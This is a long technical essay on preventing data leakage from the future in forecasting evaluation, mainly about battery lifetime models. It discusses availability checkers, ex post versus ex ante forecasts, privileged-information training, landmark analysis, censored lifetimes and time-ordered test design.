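The impossibility proof uses the halting problem. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no procedure can decide, for every computer program, whether it will eventually stop. Fonseca constructs a pipeline that holds a value from the future while simulating a program one step at a time. The pipeline leaves the value alone unless the program stops, in which case it marks the value as available and uses it. The pipeline therefore leaks if and only if the program stops, so a method that could certify every pipeline would solve the halting problem. A search through enough cases will eventually find a leak if there is one, but if there is none, the search may never end.

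The trick depends on letting the data's values determine when something counts as available. Fonseca's restricted class prevents this by allowing a pipeline to compute an availability time only from the current time, fixed dates, fixed delays and other availability times. A pipeline can therefore use "seven days after the sample", but it cannot treat abnormal laboratory results as available at once and normal ones a day later, because that time depends on the result. If the hospital has recorded when it released each result, the pipeline can use those times and stay within the class.

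For these pipelines, the checker works through the steps in order and gives each result the latest availability time among its inputs, as in the provenance audit. A centred five-point average at cycle $t$ is therefore available at $t+2$, and the checker rejects any forecast at $t$ that uses it. Labelling the average with an earlier date doesn't change this, because the checker still tracks the inputs. Checking time grows in proportion to the number of steps. In tests with 10 to 100,000 steps, it grew as the number of steps to the power 1.02. Very complicated availability rules take much longer to check, but ordinary pipelines rarely need them.

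The guarantee depends on the declared availability times, which the checker does not verify. If someone declares that discharge codes are available on admission, a model that uses them at admission will pass. The checker also assumes that later readings in a series never become available before earlier ones. It examines pipelines written in Fonseca's own small language, so the guarantee holds for ordinary code only if the code is translated faithfully. It can't detect whether a language model was trained on text from after the cutoff.

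Fonseca compared the checker with two tests that run the pipeline. The *two-run test* picks a sample of times and alters the data after each one, much like the replacement test above. The *tiling test* cuts the data into windows in different ways and checks that the results agree. The comparison used 33 leaking pipelines and 20 clean ones.

| Method | Leaks missed, out of 33 | False alarms, out of 20 |
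|---|---|---|
| Fonseca's checker | 0 | 15 |
| Two-run test | 18 | 0 |
| Tiling test | 33 | 0 |

These rates are not typical, because Fonseca designed the pipelines to be difficult. The two-run test misses some leaks because they occur only between the times it samples, and others because they depend on a threshold that its changes to the data don't cross. Testing every cutoff and trying more extreme changes would catch many of them. The false alarms come from equally artificial pipelines, which subtract a future value from itself or pass it to a step that ignores it. The checker does not examine the arithmetic, so it treats the value as if it affects the result.

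A smaller comparison on real market data better shows the difference in practice. The checker accepted all four clean pipelines and rejected all five leaking ones, while the two-run test found four of the five leaks. The test missed a leak involving figures published weekly with a short delay, because the later data happened not to change the decision at the times it sampled.

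## What a full-trajectory model is good for

A model that fails the truncation test cannot make a forecast at the cutoff, but it can serve as a reference for models that do. Its usefulness as a reference depends on which information from after the cutoff it uses.

### Ex post and ex ante forecasts

An *ex ante* forecast uses only information available in advance, while an *ex post* forecast uses later values of the inputs. A heating company predicting tomorrow's demand must put a weather forecast into its model, which makes its prediction ex ante. If it reruns the model afterwards with the measured temperatures, the new prediction is ex post. According to the textbook section *Forecasting with regression*, ex post forecasts are not genuine forecasts, but comparing the two helps to find the source of an error. A large error in both suggests a poor model, while one only in the ex ante forecast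 suggests that the inputs were hard to predict.

The encyclopedia entry *Ex ante forecasts* (Gass and Harris, 2001) defines them as forecasts made "without any knowledge of the period to be forecast". That is slightly too strict, since a company already knows next year's public holidays. *Information Content of DSGE Forecasts* (2018), which compares models of national economies, points out that researchers usually test the latest version of a model, which they may have designed with the test period in mind. In that case the forecasts are not truly ex ante, even if all the model's inputs were known in advance.

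*Systematic Evaluation of TabPFN-TS and Chronos-2 for Zero-Shot Heat Load Forecasting* (Spoek, Ben Hicham and colleagues, 2026) measured the difference on a heating network in Munich, using two pretrained models to forecast demand 24 hours ahead from 208 starting points. With measured temperatures, RMSE was 11.9% of average demand for TabPFN-TS and 11.4% for Chronos-2. With predicted temperatures, it was 12.8% and 12.6%, relative increases of 7.4% and 10.1%. Most of the error therefore did not come from the weather forecast. The gap would probably be wider for forecasts a week ahead, because the weather is harder to predict that far in advance.

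An ex post forecast may use later values of its predictors, but not of the variable being forecast. A forecast of heat demand can therefore use the measured temperature, which is not computed from heat demand. The battery model with an RMSE of 0.15 cycles uses the knee point, which is computed from the same capacity curve as the end of life, so it is not even an ex post forecast in the textbook's sense.

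Greenbank and Howey (2021), in *Automated feature extraction and selection for data-driven models*, come closer to a real ex post forecast for batteries. They divided each battery's life into 12-hour periods and trained a model to estimate the capacity lost in each. Its main inputs were the shares of time the battery had spent in certain ranges of voltage, current, temperature and power. For test batteries, they assumed perfect knowledge of future use but none of future health, and added up the estimated losses to get the whole capacity curve. The median error was 2.6% for the knee and 1.3% for end of life.

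Future voltage, however, depends on the battery's wear as well as its use. A worn battery's voltage drops sooner under the same current, so the time it spends in a voltage range partly reflects the capacity it has already lost. The method's most frequently selected feature was the share of time spent between 3.12 and 3.51 volts. An engineer who knew only the planned currents would not have this number and would probably make larger errors. Greenbank and Howey also kept only batteries that lasted between 15 and 40 days, which nobody could have checked at the start.

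### What extra information guarantees

Let $\mathcal{F}$ be what the forecaster knows at the cutoff and $\mathcal{G}$ a larger set of information that includes $\mathcal{F}$. The best forecasts of an outcome $Y$ under squared error are the averages $f=\mathbb{E}[Y\mid\mathcal{F}]$ and $g=\mathbb{E}[Y\mid\mathcal{G}]$. Holzmann and Eulert (2014), in *The role of the information set for forecasting*, prove that

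$$\mathbb{E}\big[(Y-g)^2\big]\le\mathbb{E}\big[(Y-f)^2\big].$$

The smallest achievable mean squared error cannot rise as information is added. Writing $Y-f$ as $(Y-g)+(g-f)$ and squaring shows why:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(Y-f)^2\big]=\mathbb{E}\big[(Y-g)^2\big]+\mathbb{E}\big[(g-f)^2\big].$$

The cross term disappears because $Y-g$ has mean zero conditional on $\mathcal{G}$. The last term is never negative, and it is zero only if the extra information never changes the forecast. *Forecastability as an Information-Theoretic Limit on Prediction* (2026) similarly states that more variables improve probabilistic forecasts only as far as they add information about the outcome.

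Holzmann and Eulert call $f$ and $g$ *ideal* forecasts, meaning that the forecaster has the correct model. A forecaster who fits a model has to estimate its parameters from limited data, and every extra feature makes that harder. Suppose someone fits a linear regression with one useful feature to 42 batteries, then adds 19 useless ones. If all the features are normally distributed, the expected squared error on new batteries rises by 95%, which raises RMSE by about 40%.

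Smaller effects of this kind are common in practice. In *Forecasting Against a Published Ceiling* (2026), a study of university admissions, a linear model with 13 inputs had an average error of 68.4, compared with 67.9 for one with three inputs. Spoek and colleagues found that 12 weeks of past data gave the best hourly forecasts, and that extending this to a year brought no improvement. Even true future values can make a forecast worse. *Shock covariates and continuous memory* (2026) gave models of Ecuador's GDP the oil prices that were later observed. One model improved, but another got worse because it overestimated the growth that would follow a 48% rise in the oil price. That test covers only three quarters, so it is little more than an illustration.

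The inequality also depends on how the modeller measures error. Suppose there are equal numbers of two types of battery, A and B. Nine in ten of each type last 1,000 cycles, and the rest last 1,100 if they are type A and 900 if they are type B. Without knowing the type, the best forecast under squared error is 1,000 cycles for every battery. With the type, it is 1,010 for A and 990 for B. RMSE falls from 31.6 to 30 cycles, but the mean absolute error rises from 10 to 18. Holzmann and Eulert show that the inequality holds for other measures only if the forecast suits the measure. For absolute error, that means forecasting the median, which is 1,000 cycles for both types.

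A more serious limitation is that the gap in error between an early-stage forecaster and an upper-bound reference model can't be interpreted as room for improvement. When the complete curve determines the outcome, as it does for the two-slope batteries, a model that uses the whole curve can in principle reach zero error, however predictable the batteries are early in life. A better algorithm may close part of the gap, but other parts may require a different sensor or depend on events that have not happened yet.

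### More useful ceilings

A reference model is more informative if it adds only the next stretch of data instead of the full trajectory. Suppose a model that uses the first 100 cycles has an RMSE of 150 cycles, and one that uses the first 150 has an RMSE of 120 on the same batteries. Fifty more cycles of testing then reduce the error by 30 cycles, and a laboratory can compare that reduction with the cost of the extra testing. Plotting error against the cutoff cycle shows this trade-off over the battery's whole life.

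With simulated data, researchers can calculate the best accuracy an early forecast could achieve. *Beyond Average Error through Oracle-Informed Stress Tests for Time-Series Forecasting* (2026) compares models with an *oracle*, a forecaster given the process that generates the data and its hidden state just before the forecast, but no later information. For the two-slope batteries at cycle 300, an oracle limited to capacity readings would have the RMSE of 294 cycles calculated earlier, which is a more realistic target than zero. The models in the study receive only the last 512 observations, so part of the gap between them and the oracle comes from missing information rather than poor modelling.

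When a forecast feeds into a decision, perfect foresight provides a useful upper limit, because the value of a perfect forecast isn't obvious beforehand. *When Forecast Accuracy Fails* (2026) simulates a storage battery that buys and sells electricity on a short-term market. Its comparison includes an "Oracle" that uses the prices that later occurred, and the study scores every other forecast by the value it captures relative to the oracle. The battery follows the same trading rule with every forecast, so differences in the score come from the forecasts. If the oracle earned only slightly more than a simple forecast, there would be little reason to build a better forecast.

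*Operational Value of Multi-Horizon Load Forecasts for Energy Management* (2026) makes a similar comparison for a small local power grid and calls its perfect-forecast case "an upper information bound rather than a deployable controller". The real forecasts had an R² of 0.20 one hour ahead, but −0.76 at six hours and −1.91 at twelve, so at the two longer horizons they were worse than always predicting the average load. Comparing the real forecasts only with the perfect one would not show this.

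### A floor for battery forecasts

A floor is the score of a method that uses little or no information. In *Selecting the appropriate features in battery lifetime predictions*, Geslin, van Vlijmen and colleagues (2023) calculated floors for the batteries of Severson and colleagues, who had charged them in many different ways but discharged them all in the same way. Geslin and colleagues averaged each result over ten random splits.

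Predicting the mean lifetime for every battery gave an average error of 41.2%. A random forest given only the charging protocol had an error of 26.4%, and a linear model with the same inputs had an error of 29.7%. A model with a 25% error on these batteries is therefore much better than predicting the mean, but barely better than the random forest that uses only the protocol. These margins are uncertain, because the error from predicting the mean had a standard deviation of 7.4 percentage points across splits.

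Geslin and colleagues then trained random forests on ageing data, using features similar to Greenbank and Howey's. Models with charging data were equally accurate whether the features came from cycle 1 or cycle 150. Models with discharge data were much less accurate at first, but improved steadily and nearly matched them after more than 100 cycles. When they explicitly added the protocol to the inputs, all the models had roughly the same error. Much of the charging models' early advantage therefore came from the protocol, which is already fixed at cycle 1.

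This advantage should shrink when all the batteries use the same protocol. To check, Geslin and colleagues took five protocols with at least six batteries each. They held out all the batteries on one protocol, trained on the rest, and tested on the held-out batteries. In the table, 1C is the current that would charge the battery in one hour, so "5.0C to 67%" means charging at five times that current until the battery is 67% full.

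| Protocol left out | Batteries | Mean life (standard deviation) | Charging model: mixed protocols → left-out protocol | Discharge model: mixed protocols → left-out protocol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.0C to 67%, then 4.0C | 6 | 1,116 (402) | 13.3% → 35.9% | 18.8% → 25.0% |
| 5.3C to 54%, then 4.0C | 8 | 1,074 (121) | 14.9% → 18.2% | 22.7% → 18.0% |
| 5.6C to 19%, then 4.6C | 7 | 963 (138) | 13.1% → 7.0% | 19.2% → 10.2% |
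| 5.6C to 36%, then 4.3C | 8 | 931 (126) | 15.3% → 8.1% | 22.5% → 11.7% |
| 4.8C throughout | 9 | 1,032 (550) | 17.3% → 13.4% | 21.0% → 20.0% |

The discharge model clearly beat the charging model on one protocol and tied it on another, but lost on the other three. This only weakly supports the paper's conclusion that models with charging features transfer less well. Geslin and colleagues attribute two of the charging model's wins to the batteries' similar lifetimes, which were also fairly close to the overall average of 802 cycles. They discount the third win because three long-lived outliers dominate the errors, but those three batteries are a third of the group. An error of 13.4% is hard to achieve in such a varied group without telling individual batteries apart, so the charging data probably contain information about more than the protocol.

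Each group also needs its own baseline, which is the error from forecasting the group's mean for every battery. In the 5.3C group, the standard deviation is 11% of the mean, so this error would average roughly 11% at most. Both models had an error of about 18%. A factory with past results for the same kind of battery would get better forecasts from the mean of those results than from either model. The groups are also very small. Geslin and colleagues cite estimates that even a simple model needs at least 9 to 13 batteries per protocol to capture the differences between them.

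The engineer chooses the charging protocol before the first cycle, so it is known in time to be used for prediction. Whether it belongs in the model depends on the question. An engineer who wants to know how charging speed affects battery life needs it as an input. A factory that wants to remove weak batteries from a production line charges them all the same way, so the protocol cannot identify the weak ones. Geslin and colleagues call its use for the second purpose data leakage, and their 2023 preprint was titled *Battery lifetime predictions: information leakage from unblinded training*. In Kapoor and Narayanan's scheme, the fault is closer to a test set from the wrong distribution than to an illegitimate feature, because the test measures how well the model compares protocols when the factory needs it to compare batteries.

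### Complete curves as labels and targets

The rule against later data applies only to features. Labels should be as accurate as possible, and the complete curve is usually their best source. *Spectral Analysis of Approximated Capacity Fade Curvature for Lithium-Ion Batteries* (2025), for example, smooths a finished capacity curve, calculates its curvature and uses a segmentation algorithm to divide the battery's life into three phases. The boundaries are the *knee onset*, where a straight line stops fitting the fade, and the later knee. A modeller could use these phases as labels to train a classifier that estimates a working battery's current phase from measurements made so far.

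If a modeller drops the batteries that have no knee, the classifier won't learn to recognise them, although some of the batteries it is used on will have no knee. These batteries need their own label, such as "no knee by cycle 1,000". *Chemistry-aware battery degradation prediction under simulated real-world cyclic protocols* (2025) distinguishes curves with and without significant knees by comparing the slope of each segment with that of the previous one, and also trains a random forest to predict the knee point.

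The leaking models used the knee as an input, but a model can instead predict it from early data. That forecast is useful in itself because manufacturers may want to replace a battery at the knee, as Greenbank and Howey note. *A Transferable Physics-Informed Framework for Battery Degradation Diagnosis* favours the knee's onset for early warnings, since rapid fading is already under way at the knee.

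A predicted knee can also be a legitimate feature in a lifetime model. It is a function of early measurements, so it passes the truncation test. It therefore can't improve an ideal forecast based on those measurements, but it may help a fitted model use them better. The modeller must predict each training battery's knee with a model that was not trained on that battery. Otherwise the predicted knees will be more accurate for the training batteries than for new ones, and the lifetime model will rely on them too much.

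### Later data as help during training

Training with later measurements can improve an early-stage forecaster even if it never receives them in use. Vladimir Vapnik and Akshay Vashist introduced this idea in 2009 as *learning using privileged information*, meaning information available only during training. Karlsson, Willbo and colleagues (2021), in *Using Time-Series Privileged Information for Provably Efficient Learning of Prediction Models*, applied it to measurements made between the forecast and the outcome. They proved that these measurements let a model learn from fewer examples if the series follows a linear process with normally distributed noise.

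A case with one intermediate measurement shows where the gain comes from. Let $X_1$ be capacity at the cutoff, $X_2$ capacity some time later and $Y$ the lifetime, each measured as a deviation from its average:

$$X_2=aX_1+\varepsilon_1,\qquad Y=bX_2+\varepsilon_2.$$

The forecaster needs the product $ab$, which links $X_1$ to $Y$. One way to get it is to regress $Y$ directly on $X_1$. The other is to estimate $a$ and $b$ in separate regressions and multiply them. With $n$ training batteries, where $s^2$, $\sigma_1^2$ and $\sigma_2^2$ are the variances of $X_1$, $\varepsilon_1$ and $\varepsilon_2$, the variances of the two estimates are approximately

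$$\underbrace{\frac{b^2\sigma_1^2+\sigma_2^2}{n s^2}}_{\text{direct}}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\underbrace{\frac{b^2\sigma_1^2}{n s^2}+\frac{a^2\sigma_2^2}{n(a^2s^2+\sigma_1^2)}}_{\text{in two steps}}.$$

If $a$, $b$ and all three variances are 1, these come to $2/n$ and $1.5/n$, so 75 batteries with the intermediate measurement give as precise an estimate as 100 without it. Both methods need only $X_1$ to make a forecast. With enough batteries they converge on the same forecast, which fits Karlsson and colleagues' finding on three real datasets that privileged data help most when examples are scarce. *Efficient learning of nonlinear prediction models with time-series privileged information* (2022), which extends the method to nonlinear processes, notes that such data can benefit only learning, not inference. However, if $X_1$ affects lifetime in some way that $X_2$ does not capture, the two-step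 estimate is biased, and more data won't correct it.

Another approach is *distillation*, in which a *teacher* model makes predictions using the privileged data and a *student* model learns to reproduce those predictions without the data. The decomposition of squared error given earlier shows when this should help. A student that learns from real outcomes must average out noise with a mean square of $\mathbb{E}[(Y-f)^2]$. If it learns from an ideal teacher's forecasts $g$, the noise is only $\mathbb{E}[(g-f)^2]$, because the teacher has removed the part that even the privileged data can't explain. But a teacher given the complete degradation curve predicts the lifetime exactly, so $g=Y$ and its forecasts are identical to the labels. A teacher given data from somewhat past the cutoff is therefore more useful than one given the whole curve.

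*One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), a critical review of work on self-distillation, reaches a compatible rule. It considers privileged information safe if the student can reconstruct it from what it has at test time, and riskier the more it presupposes the solution. An average over the next few cycles may be reconstructable from the early measurements, but a knee that has left no trace in them is not.

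When a student model improves after distillation from a full-trajectory teacher, part of the gain might have come from having any good teacher rather than from the later data. In *Foundation Models Knowledge Distillation For Battery Capacity Degradation Forecast* (2025), the teacher is a large pretrained model with no special access to later data, yet two of the students, Autoformer and FEDformer, had smaller errors after distillation on at least six of the eight test batteries. *Longitudinal Risk Prediction in Mammography with Privileged History Distillation* (2026) notes that differences in design between teacher and student also make the gain harder to attribute. Its privileged data are a patient's earlier scans, which may be missing when a clinic uses the model. A fair comparison would train the same student three times: without a teacher, with a teacher limited to early data, and with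 a teacher that also has the later data.

### Explaining old records and scoring forecasts

Complete curves are well suited to studying how batteries aged. Pregowska and Marynowicz sorted their curves into four groups by shape and found that one group faded almost linearly, while others faded faster late in life. They also found that curvature was lowest and varied least among recommissioned batteries. These findings describe finished tests, so leakage arises only if someone uses a battery's group as an input to a lifetime forecast.

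Later data can also make forecast scoring more precise. *Using Proxies to Improve Forecast Evaluation* (2021) uses frequent price readings from the period being forecast to compare financial forecasts more precisely. The forecasts still use only what was known beforehand. A battery laboratory could similarly date end of life from a smoothed complete curve instead of the first noisy reading below 80%, and score early forecasts against that date. It would have to fix the smoothing method before looking at the forecasts, so that it couldn't choose the one that favours its own model.

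### Labelling the models in a results table

*Forecasting Against a Published Ceiling* puts forecasts made before universities publish their quotas in one panel and forecasts made afterwards in others. A table of battery results can likewise use a separate panel for models that use data from after the cutoff. The main figures from Pregowska and Marynowicz's comparison might then look like this. The floor is the spread of outcomes implied by their early model's scores, and the five-cycle cutoff is inferred from a matching row elsewhere in their results.

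| Role | Inputs | Latest data used from the test battery | Could run at cycle 5? | Test batteries | RMSE in cycles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Floor | None (average for every battery) | None | Yes | Not given | About 4.7 |
| Early-stage forecaster | Capacity in early cycles | Cycle 5 | Yes | Not given | 2.05 |
| *Models that use later data* | | | | | |
| Upper-bound reference, not for use | Capacity and full-trajectory descriptors | End of the record | No | Not given | 0.15 |

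The label has to be in the row because readers copy numbers out of tables without the surrounding text. "Full feature set" would be a poor name for the last row, since it suggests that the other models are incomplete. The result in bold and any figure in the abstract should come from models that could run at the cutoff. The column for test batteries also matters, because a count in each row could have shown whether the study tested the two models on different batteries.

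## Designing a test that respects time order

To test how an early-stage forecaster would have performed in use, a researcher picks a past date, removes all data that became available later, makes the forecasts, and only then looks at the outcomes. In *Time-Consistent Prediction in Higher Education*, Fauszt (2026) sets four conditions for this kind of test: a stated cutoff, inputs known by the cutoff, a population whose outcomes were still undecided at that point, and training data that precede the test data. Of the 11 student dropout studies Fauszt reviewed, two met all four conditions and six did not even partly meet any of them.

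### State the forecast

The first step is to write the forecast as a specific question. For example, will a battery that has just completed cycle 300 fall below 80% of its initial capacity by cycle 500? This question fixes the unit (one battery), the cutoff (cycle 300), the target (falling below 80% by cycle 500) and the lead time (up to 200 cycles). The researcher needs the unit to split the data, the cutoff to truncate the records, and the target to identify which batteries have a known outcome.

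The lead time should depend on the decision the forecast will inform. If a replacement battery takes 50 cycles to arrive, a warning ten cycles ahead is too late, so a forecast made at cycle 300 should predict whether the battery will fail between cycles 350 and 500. Without a fixed lead time, the score also includes easier forecasts made shortly before failure. *Discrete proportional-hazards modelling of lithium-ion battery end of life under interval inspection* measured this effect in a simulation, where the average AUC was 0.81 for forecasts made sixteen inspections before end of life and 0.89 for those made one inspection before.

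### Cut the raw records first

Next, before running any code that joins tables or computes features, the researcher deletes all data about each test battery that became available after the cutoff. The order matters because a join can copy later information into an earlier row. Suppose one table has a temperature for every day and another has a capacity test for every Monday. Software that matches each day to the nearest test will pair Friday's temperature with the following Monday's test result.

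Tables with one row per battery are even riskier because they may contain values recorded when testing ended, such as total charge delivered or reason for removal. These columns often have no dates, so deleting late rows does not remove them. Researchers have to drop any column unless they know when its values became available.

The features of a training battery should also come only from its first 300 cycles, although the label comes from later in its record. Ahmed (2026), in *Time-Series Foundation Models That Understand Data Revisions*, applies this rule to economic statistics, which agencies often revise after publication. The inputs of each training example are the figures as they stood on that example's date. Otherwise the model would learn from corrected figures and then have to forecast from uncorrected ones. Ahmed has so far run the method only on synthetic data.

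### Keep only the units still at risk

Including batteries that wore out before the cutoff can make a useless model look good, because their lifetimes are already in their records. By cycle 600, the two-slope battery with its knee at 400 has reached end of life, while the other two still have identical capacities of 0.94. The best forecast for both is therefore still 1,100 cycles, which gives an RMSE of 180 and an R² of 0. If the researcher keeps the worn-out battery in the test, RMSE falls to 147 and R² rises to 0.75.

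Medical researchers solve this problem with landmark analysis. According to *A comparison of the beta‐geometric model with landmarking for dynamic prediction*, Anderson, Cain and Gelber first suggested it to prevent immortal time bias in cancer research, and van Houwelingen later introduced it for prediction. *Random survival forests for dynamic predictions of a time-to-event outcome* describes the procedure for a landmark time $\tau$ and a prediction window of length $s$:

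1. Keep only the people who are still under observation at $\tau$ and have not yet had the event.
2. Give each person the most recent measurement made by $\tau$.
3. Follow them until $\tau+s$, and record anyone who has not had the event by then as having lasted at least that long.
4. Fit a separate model for each landmark time.

*Anatomical distribution pattern of coronary artery lesions in Kawasaki disease* used four landmarks: diagnosis, two weeks, one month and three months. Kawasaki disease can enlarge the arteries that supply the heart, and the study tested whether the degree of enlargement predicts how long recovery takes. At each landmark, it excluded patients whose arteries had already returned to normal and measured the others' recovery time from that day. Without this step, measurements taken at three months would have helped to "predict" recoveries that had already happened in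 the sixth week.

*Addressing immortal time bias in precision medicine* cites a review of studies based on national cancer databases, in which nearly 40% of the studies at risk of immortal time bias did not adjust for it. The same paper warns that choosing a landmark is not trivial. In a study of treatments, a later landmark gives more information about each patient but leaves fewer patients. A forecaster has less freedom, because the landmark is the cutoff, which depends on when the decision is made.

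### Separate units, and dates where necessary

No unit should appear in both the training and test sets. Fauszt measured the effect of breaking this rule, using six semesters of records from 1,851 students at a Hungarian university. Fauszt assigned the records to training and test sets at random, ignoring which student they belonged to. The inputs were facts that never change or hardly matter from one semester to the next, such as gender, year of birth and place of residence.

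With only the first semester's records, no student was in both the training and test sets, and gradient boosting had an AUC of 0.66. With all six semesters, every student in the test set also had records in the training set, and the AUC rose to 0.78. The added records contained almost no new information about any student, so the model had probably learned to recognise individual students. Logistic regression, which is worse at memorising, improved only from 0.62 to 0.65.

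Splitting the data by unit is enough if new units will resemble the old ones, as when a factory tests more batteries from the same batch. If the model will be used on batteries made next year, the test batteries should also be newer than the training batteries. Fauszt gives the example of a university that reforms its curriculum in 2021. A random split puts post-reform students in both the training and test sets, so the model can learn the reform's effects, which nobody forecasting in 2020 could have known.

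Some public datasets make a split by date difficult. The children's hospital database that Ganatra and colleagues reviewed shifts each patient's dates separately to protect privacy, obscuring the order in which patients arrived. They note that all three studies predicting in-hospital death from these data used random splits. The shifted dates may have left the researchers little choice.

### Use only outcomes known on the training date

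A label, like a feature, can be used for training only once it is available. A model trained on 1 January 2026 cannot learn from the lifetime of a battery that wears out in July 2026, even if the battery has been running since 2023. The benchmark that Wang and colleagues audited broke this rule by releasing correct answers before the day those answers described.

Suppose a laboratory starts 30 two-slope batteries on 1 January in each of three years, ten of each kind, and runs them for one cycle a day. On 1 January 2026 its records look like this:

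| Started | Cycles completed | Batteries that last 560 cycles | Batteries that last 920 cycles | Batteries that last 1,280 cycles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 1,096 | 10 failed | 10 failed | 10 running |
| 2024 | 731 | 10 failed | 10 running | 10 running |
| 2025 | 365 | 10 running | 10 running | 10 running |

Only 30 of the 90 batteries have a known lifetime, and those lifetimes average 680 cycles, while the true average is 920. Short-lived batteries are overrepresented among the 30 because a battery that started recently can have failed only if it failed quickly. A model trained on the failed batteries that forecasts 680 cycles for every new one has an RMSE of 379 cycles, compared with 294 for a forecast of 920. Treating the running batteries as if they had failed on 1 January makes the estimate even worse, lowering the average to 633.

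Real datasets also have missing lifetimes. In the data used by *Lie Generator Networks Extract EIS-Grade Battery Diagnostics from Pulse Relaxation Data* (2026), only 213 of 320 qualifying batteries reached the 80% threshold, so the other 107 have no lifetime. *Mismeasuring the Life of a Line of Code* tested how much such gaps can distort a model. A regression on the lifetimes of deleted lines could not use 74% of the data, and only one of its 15 features had a significant effect. A model that also used the surviving lines had six significant effects. For three of those six, the regression's estimates pointed in the opposite direction, but they were not significant.

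The correction is to treat each running battery as *censored*, which means that its lifetime is known only to exceed a certain value, here 365, 731 or 1,096 cycles. The standard way to estimate survival from such data is the Kaplan–Meier method. It goes through the failure times $t_j$ in order. If $r_j$ batteries were working and under observation just before $t_j$, and $d_j$ of them failed then, the estimated share that lasts beyond cycle $t$ is

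$$\hat S(t)=\prod_{t_j\le t}\left(1-\frac{d_j}{r_j}\right).$$

The laboratory had observed 60 batteries up to cycle 560, when 20 failed, so the estimated share surviving past that cycle is 2/3. It had observed 20 batteries up to cycle 920, when ten failed, which reduces the share to 2/3 × 1/2 = 1/3. Both shares are exactly right, and so is the estimated median lifetime of 920 cycles. The average lifetime remains unknown because no battery had run for more than 1,096 cycles by 1 January 2026, so nobody could tell from these data whether the last third would reach 1,100 cycles or 2,000.

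A model with features can use censored batteries in the same way. Training chooses the parameters that maximise

$$\prod_{\text{failed}} f(T_i\mid x_i)\;\times\prod_{\text{running}} S(c_i\mid x_i),$$

where $x_i$ are the features of battery $i$, $f$ is the probability the model gives to the observed lifetime $T_i$, and $S$ is the probability it gives to lasting beyond the current age $c_i$. A model that forecasts 680 cycles for everything does badly on the second product, because ten batteries have already passed 1,000. *Survival Analysis with Machine Learning for Predicting Li-ion Battery Remaining Useful Life* (2025) applies both traditional and machine-learning models of this type to batteries.

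These methods assume that the reason a record stops is unrelated to how long the battery would have lasted, at least among batteries with the same features. The assumption holds in the example because the batteries from the three years differ only in their starting dates. It would fail if the laboratory stopped testing batteries that looked weak.

A researcher who replays this forecast in 2029 can easily miss the problem, because by then all 90 batteries have failed and the file contains every lifetime. To recreate what was known on 1 January 2026, the researcher has to censor each lifetime that ended after that date.

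### Repeat the test at several dates

One test date may be unusual, so forecasters often use several. The review *Forecasting* (2020) describes one way to do this, *rolling-origin evaluation*, as an extension of testing from a fixed date. The researcher makes forecasts at one date, moves the date forward, adds the new data, and forecasts again. The researcher has to recalculate the at-risk set and the known labels each time.

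The result can vary a lot between cutoff dates. *Mismeasuring the Life of a Line of Code* tested its models at five cutoffs between July 2022 and July 2024. For lines removed in bulk or along with their file, concordance ranged from 0.55 to 0.72, depending on which projects were removing code at the time. With only one cutoff, these removals could have looked either almost unpredictable or moderately predictable.

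The researcher also has to decide how often to retrain the model, and the fairest schedule is the one that the operator will follow. *Quantifying Protocol-Induced Uncertainty in Comparative Predictive-Model Evaluation* (2026), a study of air pollution forecasts, compares a single split with a rolling test that retrains every month. Both tests cover the same two years, but the single split leaves out the last quarter of the earlier data. At the median European station, its training data therefore end about 637 days before the test begins, so the difference between the two scores partly reflects the effect of using an old model.

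When the target is an event within a fixed period, the test also needs a gap between the training and test periods. Suppose the target is failure within 90 days and the first test forecasts are dated 1 January 2026. For a training example dated 1 December 2025, the 90 days run until 1 March, so the outcome may not yet be known on 1 January. The last usable training example is from 3 October, and the researcher leaves out examples from the 89 days in between.

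Keeping the examples from those 89 days whose outcome is already known would add only failures. A battery that failed on 10 December can already be labeled "yes", but one that is still working can't be labeled "no" until its 90 days are over.

*4Cast Lab* (Gogas, 2026), which describes a free forecasting program, gives the required gap between training and test data as $h-1$ rows for forecasts $h$ steps ahead. The program can leave this gap but does not do so by default. *MarathonTS* (2026) uses a gap of 168 hours, the length of both its longest outcome window and its longest feature lookback. In a test that always trains on the past, only the outcome window makes a gap necessary. Features may use readings from the training period, because an operator would have those readings too.

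### When ordinary cross-validation is valid

Ordinary cross-validation ignores dates, so a model may train on March and be tested on February. For some forecasting models this is legitimate. Bergmeir, Hyndman and Koo (2018), in *A note on the validity of cross-validation for evaluating autoregressive time series*, show that it can be valid for purely *autoregressive* models, whose only inputs are earlier values of the series they forecast:

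$$y_t=g(y_{t-1},\dots,y_{t-p})+\varepsilon_t.$$

It hardly matters which rows the researcher holds out if the relation $g$ stays the same over time, the model includes every earlier value that matters and, most importantly, the errors $\varepsilon_t$ are uncorrelated. The error in one row then can't be used to predict the error in another. If the model leaves out an important earlier value, neighbouring errors become correlated, and the training rows can help the model predict the test rows.

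Where it is valid, cross-validation uses every row for both training and testing, which makes the estimated error more precise. Autoregressions include many machine-learning methods, such as neural networks that take past values as inputs (R-bloggers, *cross validation for time series*, 2016).

Lusompa (2025) disputes this result in *A Note on the Finite Sample Bias in Time Series Cross-Validation*, arguing that cross-validation is biased in general, even when the errors cannot be predicted from the past. One possible cause is that $y_t$, which contains the error $\varepsilon_t$, is the target of one row and an input in the next $p$ rows. If the row with $y_t$ as its target is in the test set and the others are in the training set, the fitted model depends slightly on the error used to score it. The argument is about finite samples, so the bias may be small in a long series.

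Neither side's argument justifies using a feature computed from data after the cutoff. The argument for cross-validation concerns which rows a model may train on, and it holds only if the inputs in every row predate the target. A knee point computed from the complete curve violates that condition in every row, in both the training and test sets.

Each battery has one lifetime to predict, whereas an autoregression forecasts every next value of a series. Cross-validation that holds out whole batteries is a reasonable test of a lifetime model if the features use no data from after the cutoff, the labels were known on the training date, and batteries made at different times are interchangeable.

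### Cutoffs measured as a share of life

Some studies describe their inputs as "the first 15% of life". This doesn't work as a rule for cutting records, because nobody can tell when a battery is 15% of the way through its life without knowing how long it will last. The batteries of Li and colleagues lasted between 1.5 and 60.9 weeks, so the cutoff would range from less than two days to nine weeks. The number of rows left in each record would also leak the battery's lifetime.

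Li and colleagues avoided both problems by using the first three weeks of data for every battery, and reported the percentage only as a description. Three weeks is 5% of the longest battery life in their collection and twice the shortest.

Counting backwards from the outcome to set prediction times, as in the sepsis example, has the same problem. Ganatra and colleagues describe a model that predicts blood clots caused by catheters. Its AUC was about the same from 24 to 72 hours before staff recognised the clot. This is useful evidence of how early the signs appear, but it doesn't measure how well the model would perform on an ordinary morning round.

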